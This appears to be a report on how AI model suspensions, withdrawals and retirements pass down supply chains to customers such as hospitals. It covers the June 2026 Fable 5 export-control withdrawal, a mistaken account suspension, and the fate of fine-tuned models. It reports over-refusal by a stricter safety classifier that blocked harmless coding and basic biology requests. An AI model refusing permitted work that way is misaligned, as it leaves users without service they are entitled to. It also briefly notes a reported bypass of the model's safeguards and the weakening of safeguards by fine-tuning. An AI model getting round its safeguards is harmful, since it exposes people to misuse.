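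The hospital also bears some risk from the software firm's other customers. Suppose the firm serves 40 hospitals through one account, and each hospital has a 0.1% chance a year of misusing the product badly enough to get the whole account suspended. The chance of at least one such suspension is about 4% a year, and each hospital can reduce only its own share of that risk.

### Why warning shrinks

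Suppose the developer gives 30 days' notice that it will withdraw a model. The cloud platform takes five days to tell the software firm, and the firm takes five more to tell the hospital, which leaves the hospital 20 days. If the firm had promised the hospital 90 days' notice, it would be 70 days short and might be in breach of contract.

Faster communication would do little to close that gap. Even if both companies passed on the warning within the hour, the hospital would get 30 days' notice, 60 days less than the firm promised. Most of the shortfall arises because the firm promised more notice than it receives. The firm would also have nobody to claim against, since the developer gave the 30 days it had promised. Unless the firm's contract with the hospital excuses stops that begin upstream, the firm has to bear the cost.

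A direct contract between the software firm and the developer gives the end customer a little more time. Anthropic must give notice of termination on Bedrock to the software firm rather than to AWS. This removes one delay and would leave the hospital with 25 days in the example.

The time allowed for fixing a breach also shrinks on the way to the end customer. Cohere's 14 days start when the software firm receives the notice. If the firm needs four days to work out which hospital caused the problem and two more to reach the right person there, the hospital has eight days left. If a suspension takes effect immediately, the hospital gets no time to fix the breach first.

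Cohere's Bedrock terms also let Cohere stop supporting a version, or stop keeping it available on the cloud platform, once it falls outside the two most recent updates. If Cohere updated a model every three months, it could drop a new version after six months. A hospital that took nine months to approve a clinical product using that version could finish its tests after Cohere's obligation had ended.

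### Evidence starts at the bottom of the chain

Evidence of misuse usually arises downstream, but companies upstream have the widest powers to stop a model. A doctor or hospital manager may be the first to know that colleagues are sending letters without reading them. AWS may see only requests from the software firm's account. Its terms let it share information about a model's use with the model's developer, provided the information excludes the customer's content.

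Providers use contracts to get evidence of violations from further down the chain. Cohere's terms require a customer to report any breach by one of its users immediately and to follow Cohere's instructions, which may include restricting that user. AWS requires a customer to suspend an end user's access immediately on learning of a violation by that user. The customer is often in the best position to act, because a software firm can close a single doctor's login.

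Software firms also have an incentive to avoid their duty to report. Cohere treats a user's breach as the customer's own, so a firm that reports one provides evidence against itself. The 14-day cure period reduces this risk for ordinary breaches, and an early report may persuade Cohere to restrict one user instead of the whole firm. But a firm that doubts Cohere will treat it fairly may still prefer to handle the problem without telling Cohere.

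Distributors and developers also collect evidence without waiting for a report. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that automated checks may look for violations of the developers' policies, and that AWS stores certain models' inputs and outputs for this purpose. ConductAtlas (2026) reported in June that AWS had changed its terms so that it could tell Anthropic about metadata in requests to Anthropic's models.

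Anthropic went further with its most capable models. An AWS announcement, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos and future models*, says all traffic for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or greater capability must be retained for 30 days. The stated purpose is to let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. Once a customer opts in, the data leaves AWS's security boundary. Anthropic therefore no longer has to rely on AWS or the software firm for evidence about the use of these models, as it does for most models on Bedrock.

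Better evidence should mean fewer mistaken suspensions, but it also means less privacy for the hospital. Its prompts contain consultation notes, and many hospitals choose a cloud platform partly to keep such material within one company's systems. More data also does not always settle a case. A reviewer who saw 300 letters about opioid doses might not be able to tell a pain clinic from a criminal scheme without asking the hospital.

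### A model contract written for the customer

The contract toolkit by Bridge and colleagues is meant to correct some of these problems. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade body, published it in July 2026, and six of the toolkit's nine authors work in-house at companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One. Each section opens with terms that favour the customer, and some add fallback wording that a supplier might accept, with a note on what the customer would lose. The terms are binding only if companies put them in a contract.

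Before the contract starts, the supplier must tell the customer which base model the product uses and summarise the model developer's important restrictions. The supplier must also summarise the main terms of its own licence from the developer, as far as that licence allows. The customer can ask for the same information at any time during the contract. A hospital with this clause would know which of the agreements on AWS's page applied to it.

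Under a second clause, the customer must follow the developer's material restrictions only if the supplier disclosed them in writing before the contract took effect. Bridge and colleagues similarly advise the customer's lawyers to insist that material changes to the supplier's own acceptable use policy require the customer's consent or give the customer a right to terminate. Otherwise, the supplier could change the contract by editing its policy.

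The supplier must also promptly report any material change to its upstream licences that could affect the customer, and any change of base model. The toolkit does not define "promptly" in days, so a hospital that needs a fixed period would have to add one.

These clauses do not bind the developer. Suppose Anthropic introduced a new restriction on clinical letters halfway through the hospital's contract. The hospital could carry on without breaching its contract with the software firm, because the firm had not disclosed the restriction at the start. But Anthropic could still suspend the firm for the hospital's conduct, and the letters would stop, although the clause would strengthen the hospital's claim for compensation. Other parts of the toolkit deal with exporting customised models and with continuity of service.

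A hospital could also breach the toolkit's standard list of prohibited uses without realizing it. The list includes operating services responsible for people's immediate health or safety, unless the supplier has given written permission. Drafting letters after appointments may fall outside that description, but a hospital would be wise to get permission anyway.

### What a supplier would object to

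A software firm would object most to the clause that fixes the restrictions on the day the contract starts, because its own obligations keep changing. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, and Google (2026) reserves a similar right in a cloud agreement filed for UK public-sector buyers. The firm would have to obey each new rule but could not require the hospital to do so.

The toolkit makes this worse for the firm by including a promise from the firm that, for the length of the contract, the customer's permitted use will not breach the base model's terms. The developer alone could make a change that breaks that promise. If the hospital then claimed its losses from the firm, the firm would probably recover little from the developer, which had acted within its rights.

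Some suppliers would also resist naming the base model. A supplier may regard its choice of model as a trade secret, or may send different tasks to different models and change them often. This objection is weaker when the customer is a hospital, because the hospital needs to know which rules apply to its doctors. A confidentiality clause could protect the supplier's commercial interest.

Suppliers would find it harder still to promise stability. Bridge and colleagues suggest that a customer harmed by a material change should be able to stay on the previous version for a reasonable period or leave without penalty. A software firm cannot keep a customer on the previous version once the developer has retired it. A reluctant supplier might instead propose the toolkit's fallback wording, under which the supplier may modify the service at any time and does not guarantee that it will stay the same.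 The drafters warn that this wording could arguably excuse the supplier even when it breaks an express promise.

The right to leave is probably the easiest of these protections to negotiate. If a new upstream rule makes the product unsuitable for a hospital, the hospital can end its contract, and the software firm loses one customer but keeps its account with the developer. The hospital still has to find another way to write its letters.

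## What happened when developers cut off customers or withdrew a model?

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two new models from all its customers the same evening the US government ordered it to restrict them. AWS had promised customers 12 months' notice and Anthropic had promised 30 days', but both companies' terms let them stop service immediately when the law requires it. This withdrawal is unusually easy to trace because several companies further down the supply chain published notices of what they did, whereas cutting off a single customer leaves much less evidence.

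### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. AWS sold Fable 5 through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS from the first day (AWS, 2026), and Microsoft and Google Cloud offered it on their own platforms.

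Three days later, at 5:21pm US Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

US citizens also lost access to the models, although the order did not restrict their use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An API request typically identifies a customer's account rather than the person typing, who may be several companies down the supply chain. In the example chain, the hospital might know its doctors' citizenship, but the developer would see only requests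 from the software firm.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Such controls might allow a narrower suspension next time. But many hospitals would be reluctant to check the citizenship of every doctor who drafts a letter with the model and vouch for the result to their supplier, as these controls would require.

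### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of their report. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the administration feared hostile actors would get past the protections against malicious use. Amazon's research led to a stop that cut off customers of its own cloud business, AWS.

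Anthropic complied but objected to the evidence and the procedure. It said that the abilities in question were already widely available from other models, including weaker ones, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

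Outsiders can check only part of this dispute. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had done, but it had an interest in that result, and the government has not published its own evidence. The government could point out that Anthropic built a stronger safeguard within weeks of the order. Anthropic could reply that it would have fixed the weakness anyway, without cutting off every customer. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model should stay available while its developer fixes a weakness of uncertain severity. Anthropic has since begun working with other companies on a shared scale for rating severity.

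Anthropic may have had more warning than its customers. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, Anthropic knew the model might be pulled while downstream firms were still adding it to their products.

### How the stop passed down the chain

Anthropic's status notice appeared at 12:50am on 13 June, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). If that time is in UTC, as seems likely, the notice went up at 8:50pm Eastern on 12 June, about three and a half hours after the order arrived. AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later, telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy kept by Pingoru (2026), a service that collects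 companies' status notices.

AWS's wording is consistent with how Bedrock works, since AWS runs the models there and a developer cannot stop one without its help. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the Claude models on Microsoft's platform, Foundry, so Anthropic could presumably stop Fable 5 there itself. AWS's control over Bedrock made no difference to customers in this case because AWS cooperated.

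The companies that built products on Fable 5, or passed it on to others, told their customers about the suspension in different ways. In a note added to its launch announcement for Copilot, its coding assistant, GitHub (2026) apologised, linked to Anthropic's statement and named three Claude models that still worked. Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes requests to many developers' models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return.

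| Company | Position in the chain | First notice (Eastern time) | What it told customers | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | 12 June, about 8:50pm | Both models are off for everyone, and other models still work | 1 July |
| AWS | Distributor | 12 June, 9:26pm | Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, and other models still work | 1 July on Bedrock, with some routes failing |
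| Vercel | Distributor | Undated | Fable 5 is off, and nobody knows if or when it will return | 1 July |
| GitHub | Deployer | 12 June | Fable 5 is off in all Copilot products, and three named models still work | 1 July |
| GitLab | Deployer | 13 June | Fable 5 returns errors, and users must pick another model | Not stated |
| Google Cloud | Distributor | No entry in its release notes | A later forum post promised that the model would return soon | Soon after 1 July |
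| Microsoft Foundry | Distributor | No note on its launch post | Nothing on the launch post | Soon after 1 July |

The last two rows cover only what the companies posted on those public pages, and either company may have emailed its customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension or return, so a software firm that relied on them to track its models would have missed both.

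### What failed, and what people used instead

GitLab, which sells tools for writing and managing code, had the clearest technical failure. Its chat assistant kept offering Fable 5 after the model became unavailable, and everyone who selected it got an error. The public incident ticket, *Duo* (2026), records sustained error rates in the services behind the assistant. Engineers ended the errors by removing Fable 5 from the product, but users had to choose another model themselves. GitLab does not report that people using other models lost service.

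The effect of the stop depended partly on whether a person or a program was using the model. Claude Marketplaces, a small site that follows Anthropic's products, wrote that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, while API calls to Fable 5 returned errors. A doctor who sees an error message can pick another model from a menu, but a program that drafts 4,000 letters overnight would fail on every one unless the software firm had already set a backup model.

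Individual users seem to have found substitutes quickly. At Every, which publishes a newsletter and makes software, the chief executive asked the staff the next morning what they would use instead. One manager went back to Opus 4.8 and two colleagues to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most users still had their tools and habits from the week before. A company that had used the model for a year would probably have found the change much harder.

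The main fallback was not always available either. On 16 June, four days after the withdrawal, Opus 4.8 had problems in Copilot for 55 minutes because of a fault at an upstream provider. The next day, a faulty configuration change by GitHub made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable for 54 minutes. In its monthly availability report, GitHub said it was reducing its reliance on any single provider for a given model, so that traffic could move elsewhere during an outage. That would help if one provider's servers failed, but not if the developer withdrew the model from every provider.

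The same report lists six incidents for June but omits the loss of Fable 5. AWS closed its service notice on 15 June while telling customers that the models remained unavailable, so Pingoru shows an incident of three days and 16 hours, although the model was gone for more than 18 days. Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's notice rates the incident "minor". A hospital that compared suppliers by their published availability records could therefore miss the longest interruption of the month.

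It is reasonable to record withdrawals separately from faults, because engineers use incident records to find and fix faults, and no engineer at GitHub could have fixed this withdrawal. But the hospital needs letters whatever the cause of an interruption, so it would have to ask its supplier about withdrawals separately.

### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible".

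The model returned to Bedrock almost immediately. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 2:50 a.m. Eastern on 1 July. Every puts Anthropic's own restoration at 3:30 Eastern but doesn't specify a.m. or p.m. If both times are right, at least some Bedrock customers had the model back before Anthropic's subscribers.

However, not every route on Bedrock worked. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's products, tried three times from the United States to use an option that routes requests worldwide and got an error each time. A second type of connection failed with an error that the model did not exist. AWS now listed Fable 5 in five regions, up from two, but Stockholm, one of the original two, was no longer listed. A software firm whose product used one of the failing routes could have read that Fable 5 was back and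 still received errors.

Vercel restored the model on the same day (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). GitHub did too, according to its post on X, which traeai (2026) reproduces. The exact dates for Google Cloud and Microsoft are harder to establish. In a forum post about another new Claude model, Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of all three clouds regained access soon after 1 July but gives no dates. Microsoft kept promoting Anthropic's models during the dispute. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, it announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

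The restored service used the same underlying model, but Anthropic had added a stricter safety classifier. This smaller AI system checks requests and replies and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Vercel advised its customers to list backup models, which its gateway would try in order if Anthropic refused a request.

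*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions. For a product that drafts clinical letters, such refusals could matter more than the classifier's effect on coding. A software firm that had tested Fable 5 in the second week of June would have had to test it again in July, even though the model's name and weights had not changed.

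### Belo: one customer, more than 60 accounts

On 18 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers and prepaid cards. More than 60 staff accounts stopped working at once. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email Belo received. Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations, that its team had reviewed the signals, and that it had therefore revoked Belo's access. Anthropic did not name the policy or describe the signals in the email.

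The company could appeal only through an online form, according to its chief technology officer, Pato Molina. He complained on X, and his post spread widely. More than 15 hours later, Anthropic restored the accounts. Mint reports that Anthropic apologised for the inconvenience in a second email and said it had investigated the appeal. The phrase "false positive" is Molina's, and he qualified it with "apparently", but the quick restoration and the apology suggest that the suspension was a mistake.

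If the first email was accurate, someone at Anthropic reviewed the evidence and upheld the automated system's mistaken suspension, which shows that human review, a common proposal for preventing wrongful suspensions, can fail. The reviewer may have seen only the signals the automated system selected, with no description of Belo's business. As a fintech company, Belo plausibly handles text about fraud, stolen cards and money laundering for legitimate reasons, although nobody has said publicly what triggered the suspension.

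The email also left Belo's legal position unclear. The word "revoked" sounds permanent, but under Anthropic's commercial terms, an immediate stop without details looks more like a suspension than a termination. If those terms applied and Anthropic's suspicion was reasonable, Anthropic owed Belo nothing for the lost day.

The damage seems to have been limited to the company's internal work. Staff lost their conversation histories, software integrations and custom instructions, but neither news account reports that Belo app users were unable to send money. Staff could still work with Google's Gemini, which the company also had access to, but Molina said that moving there would mean losing the histories and integrated processes.

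It is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity ended the suspension. Molina credited the publicity, joking that "Twitter is a service", while Anthropic credited the appeal in its email. Both may have mattered, since a viral post can move an appeal up the queue. A small clinic with no social media following could only use the appeal form.

Belo's case also shows how a decision about some of an organisation's activity can affect the whole organisation. Google Cloud has since introduced a partial remedy for its own models. Since 11 November 2026, resellers and companies that serve many customers through one project have been able to attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests. Google can then trace a violation to one user, which it says helps prevent enforcement against the entire project. The software firm in the example chain could use these identifiers to protect its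 other hospitals from the consequences of one hospital's misuse, if the firm assigns them correctly and Google acts on them.

### Windsurf, FoloToy and ByteDance

Three earlier cases involved companies that used a developer's models in their own products or research, and each had a different trigger. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a maker of coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule in either explanation, so Windsurf had no violation to correct or dispute.

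Windsurf turned to other providers that hosted the same models, but warned of short-term problems because those providers didn't have enough capacity. Its customers could also connect their own Anthropic accounts. These workarounds were possible because Anthropic had restricted one buyer rather than withdrawn the models. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through, Cognition bought the company instead, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude. The 30 days' notice in Anthropic's standard terms applies to termination, not to a cut in capacity.

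In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual topics with testers and told them where to find dangerous household objects. OpenAI said it had suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies. FoloToy paused sales for a safety review and later returned the bear to the market. The suspension looks justified, but it came only after a group outside the supply chain had published its findings. Apparently neither OpenAI's monitoring nor FoloToy's own testing had stopped the toy before PIRG's researchers bought one.

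In December 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, after press reports that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology in developing a competing model. OpenAI described ByteDance's use of its API as minimal and said the suspension would last while it investigated. But ByteDance also had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and said that Microsoft had licensed it to use them. Closing a customer's account with the developer does not by itself close its account with a distributor, so OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to act as well to stop all of ByteDance's use, much as Anthropic needed AWS to act in June 2026.

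### Which stops become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often developers make mistakes. Belo's suspension reached the news because it seemed unjust and because Molina posted about it. A fraudster who loses an account has no reason to complain to a newspaper, and a legitimate company may keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. NDTV quotes a user who commented on Molina's post that the same thing had happened twice to their companies. Nobody has verified that claim, but it describes the kind of case that would normally go unreported.

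A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 business customers, 200 of them by mistake. If the news covers one in 20 of the mistaken suspensions and one in 1,960 of the 9,800 correct ones, readers hear about ten mistaken suspensions and five correct ones. Two-thirds of the suspensions in the news would then be mistakes, although the developer's error rate was 2%.

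Developers' figures on bans and appeals would help, but they are easy to misread. Dividing successful appeals by bans probably understates the error rate, because some wrongly banned customers never appeal. Dividing successful appeals by all appeals probably overstates it, because innocent customers have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. The totals also depend on what the developer counts. Belo's case would be more than 60 mistaken bans if the developer counted accounts, but one if it counted decisions. For a hospital, the useful figures would be the share of business customers that regain access after an appeal and the typical time it takes.

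Selection also skews the public record of Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 toward the users who could adapt most easily. The companies that left a public record sell tools to programmers. Such companies often publish status pages and incident tickets, and their customers can usually switch to another model from a menu. A firm that sells letter-drafting software to hospitals may tell its customers about a withdrawal in a private email, and the hospitals may tell nobody.

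## What becomes of a fine-tuned model when its base model is withdrawn?

When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, a programmer could pick another model from a menu. A firm can't replace a fine-tuned model as easily, because it usually runs only on top of the base model it started from. If the host withdraws that base model, the firm keeps its training data and test results but loses the working model.

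### Why the tuned version needs its base

Much hosted fine-tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. One such matrix, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 numbers, so the adapter for W has 131,072, or 0.8% as many as W.

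Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, and the tuned model uses the sum W + BA. The adapter's rank is 16. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more space.

The adapter is therefore a list of corrections. Suppose one weight in W is 0.52 and the correction is −0.03, so the tuned model uses 0.49. A firm that exports the adapter gets only the −0.03 and cannot work out the 0.49 without the base model. It also cannot add the correction to a different model, because that model's matrices may have different dimensions and, even if they match, the weight in the same position has a different function.

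Adapters also save the host money, because one copy of the base can serve hundreds of customers, each with its own small file. But the host has to keep the base loaded as long as it runs any of those adapters, even if only one customer is left.

A host can instead retrain all the weights, which produces a complete model that can run without the original. Exporting that model would give the customer most of the developer's work along with the customer's own, so the developer of a closed model has a strong reason to refuse.

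### Owning a tuned model without holding it

A firm can own a fine-tuned model and still have no way to run it. The model contract by Bridge and colleagues gives the customer exclusive ownership of any customisation made for it, but the drafters warn that with hosted weights this may be "a legal right without practical possession". The right still stops the supplier from using the tuned version for anyone else.

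The ownership clause suits a model tuned for one customer better than a shared product. It covers any tuning done with the customer's data or specifically for that customer. If the software firm in the example chain trained one model on letters from 40 hospitals, each hospital could read the clause as giving it exclusive ownership of the model, so the firm would need different wording.

When the contract ends, or earlier if the customer asks in writing, the supplier must hand over the customer's configuration, such as system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and parameter settings. It must also export the fine-tuning, including weight differences or adapter layers, "to the extent technically feasible". For 90 days after termination, the supplier must help the customer move to another service, and it must certify within 30 days that it has destroyed its remaining copies. Both periods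 are in brackets for the parties to negotiate, and the drafters expect some suppliers to offer only 30 days of help.

The period for help extends past the deletion date, so a hospital that discovered on day 45 that its exported file was incomplete would still be entitled to help, but the supplier would already have destroyed the original. The hospital should test the export before it lets the supplier delete anything.

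The words "technically feasible" could also cause a dispute. If the software firm tuned its model on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to export the adapter but refuse to do so. Because that obstacle is commercial rather than technical, the firm might be in breach of its contract with the hospital for not delivering the adapter, even though it never held the file.

Bridge and colleagues expect hosted suppliers to resist handing over tuned weights, and they regard portable configuration and certified destruction as the customer's real protection. They note that removing data from a trained model is extremely difficult and probably impossible. A hospital that wants its patients' notes out of the supplier's systems therefore needs the supplier to destroy the tuned model as well as the training files.

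Under the contract's fallback wording, the supplier hands over only the configuration and gives 60 days of help. The customer must then fine-tune again elsewhere with its own data. The configuration is least useful to the customers that relied most on fine-tuning. A firm that used 5,000 examples to teach its model the format of a clinical letter may have a system prompt of only two sentences, which will not reproduce that format on another model.

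OpenAI's service terms, in the version of November 2026, mention customers' fine-tuning files but have no clause on owning or exporting the resulting model. Some hosts of open-weight models offer much more. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a cloud service that tunes an open-weight model on the customer's data and returns the weights in a standard file format. The customer can run them on Crusoe's machines or download them and run them anywhere. (What control a developer keeps over downloaded weights is a separate question.)

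### How long hosts keep base and tuned models

OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions on the same day as their base models. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods, in which case the company promises as much notice as is reasonably possible, according to an August 2026 copy of the policy, *Deprecations*.

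OpenAI followed the six-month rule when it announced in April 2026 that tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano would stop on 23 October. But on 14 October it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes the discrepancy and says OpenAI's entry gives no reason for it.

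Microsoft hosts some of the same OpenAI models but retires them on a different schedule. It sets a retirement date when a model launches, normally 18 months later, and reminds customers at least 60 days beforehand. Microsoft grants no extensions, but it can retire a model early over security or compliance problems. For fine-tuned models, Microsoft first stops accepting new training on the base model and later stops running the versions customers have already trained.

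Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, the base GPT-4.1 retired on 14 October 2026, but tuned versions run until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than on OpenAI's own platform. If those versions are adapters, Microsoft has to keep the base running even though it no longer sells it separately. OpenAI's practice of ending base and tuned versions at the same time is therefore a business decision, which a large enough customer might be able to change. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

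AWS gives six months' notice before withdrawing most models from Bedrock and 45 days for the others. Both periods are shorter than the 12 months' notice its customer agreement gives for a "material functionality", which suggests that AWS does not treat a single model as one. AWS sets its own dates, which may differ from the developer's, though at least one OpenAI model on Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms instead. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises that models launched before 7 September 2026 will stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months.

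A firm using Amazon Bedrock may lose the ability to retrain a model before it loses access to the model itself. HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle* explains that customisation may be restricted once the notice period begins. After at least three months, many models enter an extended period in which existing users keep access for at least three more months, but AWS may change the price.

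| Host | Notice or lifetime of a base model | Tuned versions | New fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice by policy, but 3 months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Stop on the same day as the base | Ends for the last eligible customers on 15 December 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18 months from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | GPT-4.1 versions run for a year after the base retires | In June 2026, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models listed |
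| AWS | 6 months' notice for most models, 45 days for others | AWS may restrict customisation during the notice period | Claude, as of mid-2026 |

According to the software company Tessl, managed fine-tuning was still available in mid-2026 from Google for its Gemini models and on Bedrock for Claude. Neither service necessarily covers the newest models. Google's general API terms do not promise developers who use Gemini through its ordinary API any notice before Google ends access.

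### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI has brought the cutoff for remaining customers forward from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026.

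The new date makes the last weeks of the service nearly worthless, because a firm that tunes GPT-4.1 on 15 December can use the result for only 30 days before the base shuts down. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a newer and cheaper model, as the replacement, but Digital Matters says customers have no OpenAI base left to retrain on.

In May, customers discussed the closure in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted if OpenAI retired the base model. Another expected six months' warning, but OpenAI gave three. The first customer also said only GPT-4.1 variants were available for ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. Both families date from April 2025.

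Some of these customers could move to Microsoft, which had invited GPT-4o users to bring their training data to its platform and described itself as the only company that would offer fine-tuning of that model from April 2026. But a firm that waited for OpenAI's notice was probably too late. Under the June schedule, Microsoft would close GPT-4.1 training to new customers on 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI announced the shutdown. Existing customers could continue training until at least April 2027.

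Microsoft's June list of fine-tuned models contains no GPT-5 model either. A customer that moved to Microsoft would have gained time but still had to find a newer base model before October 2027.

### What a host can refuse or disable

A host also has more control over a fine-tuned model than over ordinary use of the base. It can decide who may start a fine-tuning job, as OpenAI did with its 60-day rule. It can also screen the training data, test the finished model before releasing it to the customer, and disable the model later. Developers want these controls because further training can weaken the base model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it.

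An automated filter screening clinical data could mistake consultation notes for dangerous material because they describe overdoses, self-harm and opioid doses. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of the software firm's 5,000 training letters. If the host rejects the whole file, the firm has no model. If the firm removes the 100 flagged letters to get the file accepted, the model learns less about the patients for whom a mistake in a letter could do the most harm.

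Testing the finished model avoids that problem because the host examines the model's behavior instead of its training data. For example, the host could send 100 dangerous requests to both the base model and the tuned model. If the base model refuses 98 and the tuned model refuses 80, the host has a good reason to withhold the tuned model. However, the firm may have paid for the training by then, and it can't tell from a failed test which letters caused the change.

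Disabling one tuned model affects much less of a customer's work than suspending its account. If the model runs as an adapter, the host can unload the adapter file and leave the firm's other work running. This would help little if all 40 hospitals shared the same adapter. Adapter files are small, so the firm could train a separate one for each hospital, but each would then be trained on fewer letters.

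A host's power to refuse a fine-tuning job matters most when a base model is about to be retired. Normally, a firm can keep using its existing fine-tuned version while it disputes the refusal. But when the base model is being retired, that version will stop working on a set date, and the firm will lose its product if the host is still refusing the job by then.

### The example firm's 92 days

Suppose the software firm tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's platform and has never used Microsoft's. On 14 October 2026 it learns that its model will stop working on 14 January 2027, which gives it 92 days. After that, requests to the model will return errors. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide to another set of retirements, warns that OpenAI does not automatically send requests to a replacement.

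When Microsoft retires an untuned model, it upgrades some customers to a newer version unless they opt out. For a hospital that uses a model to write clinical letters, an error might be safer than an automatic upgrade, because the hospital would notice if the letters stopped but might not notice if an untested model were writing them.

The firm first has to choose a new model. It could use GPT-6 Luna without fine-tuning and put detailed instructions and a few example letters in every request, or it could tune another developer's hosted model or an open-weight one. Tuning would require the original training data, which the firm may no longer have. If a hospital required the firm to delete patients' notes after training, for good privacy reasons, the firm can't repeat the training without asking for new notes and permission to use them.

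Even with the same data, the new model will make different mistakes, so the firm has to test it again. Digital Matters notes that GPT-6 Luna costs less per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) than the models it replaces, but that it reasons before answering by default. This default can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older software that connects the model to other tools. News.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's advice on changing models, warns that a swap can change the format of replies without warning and that tests before launch can miss faults that appear in real use. It recommends sending a small share of real work to the new model first.

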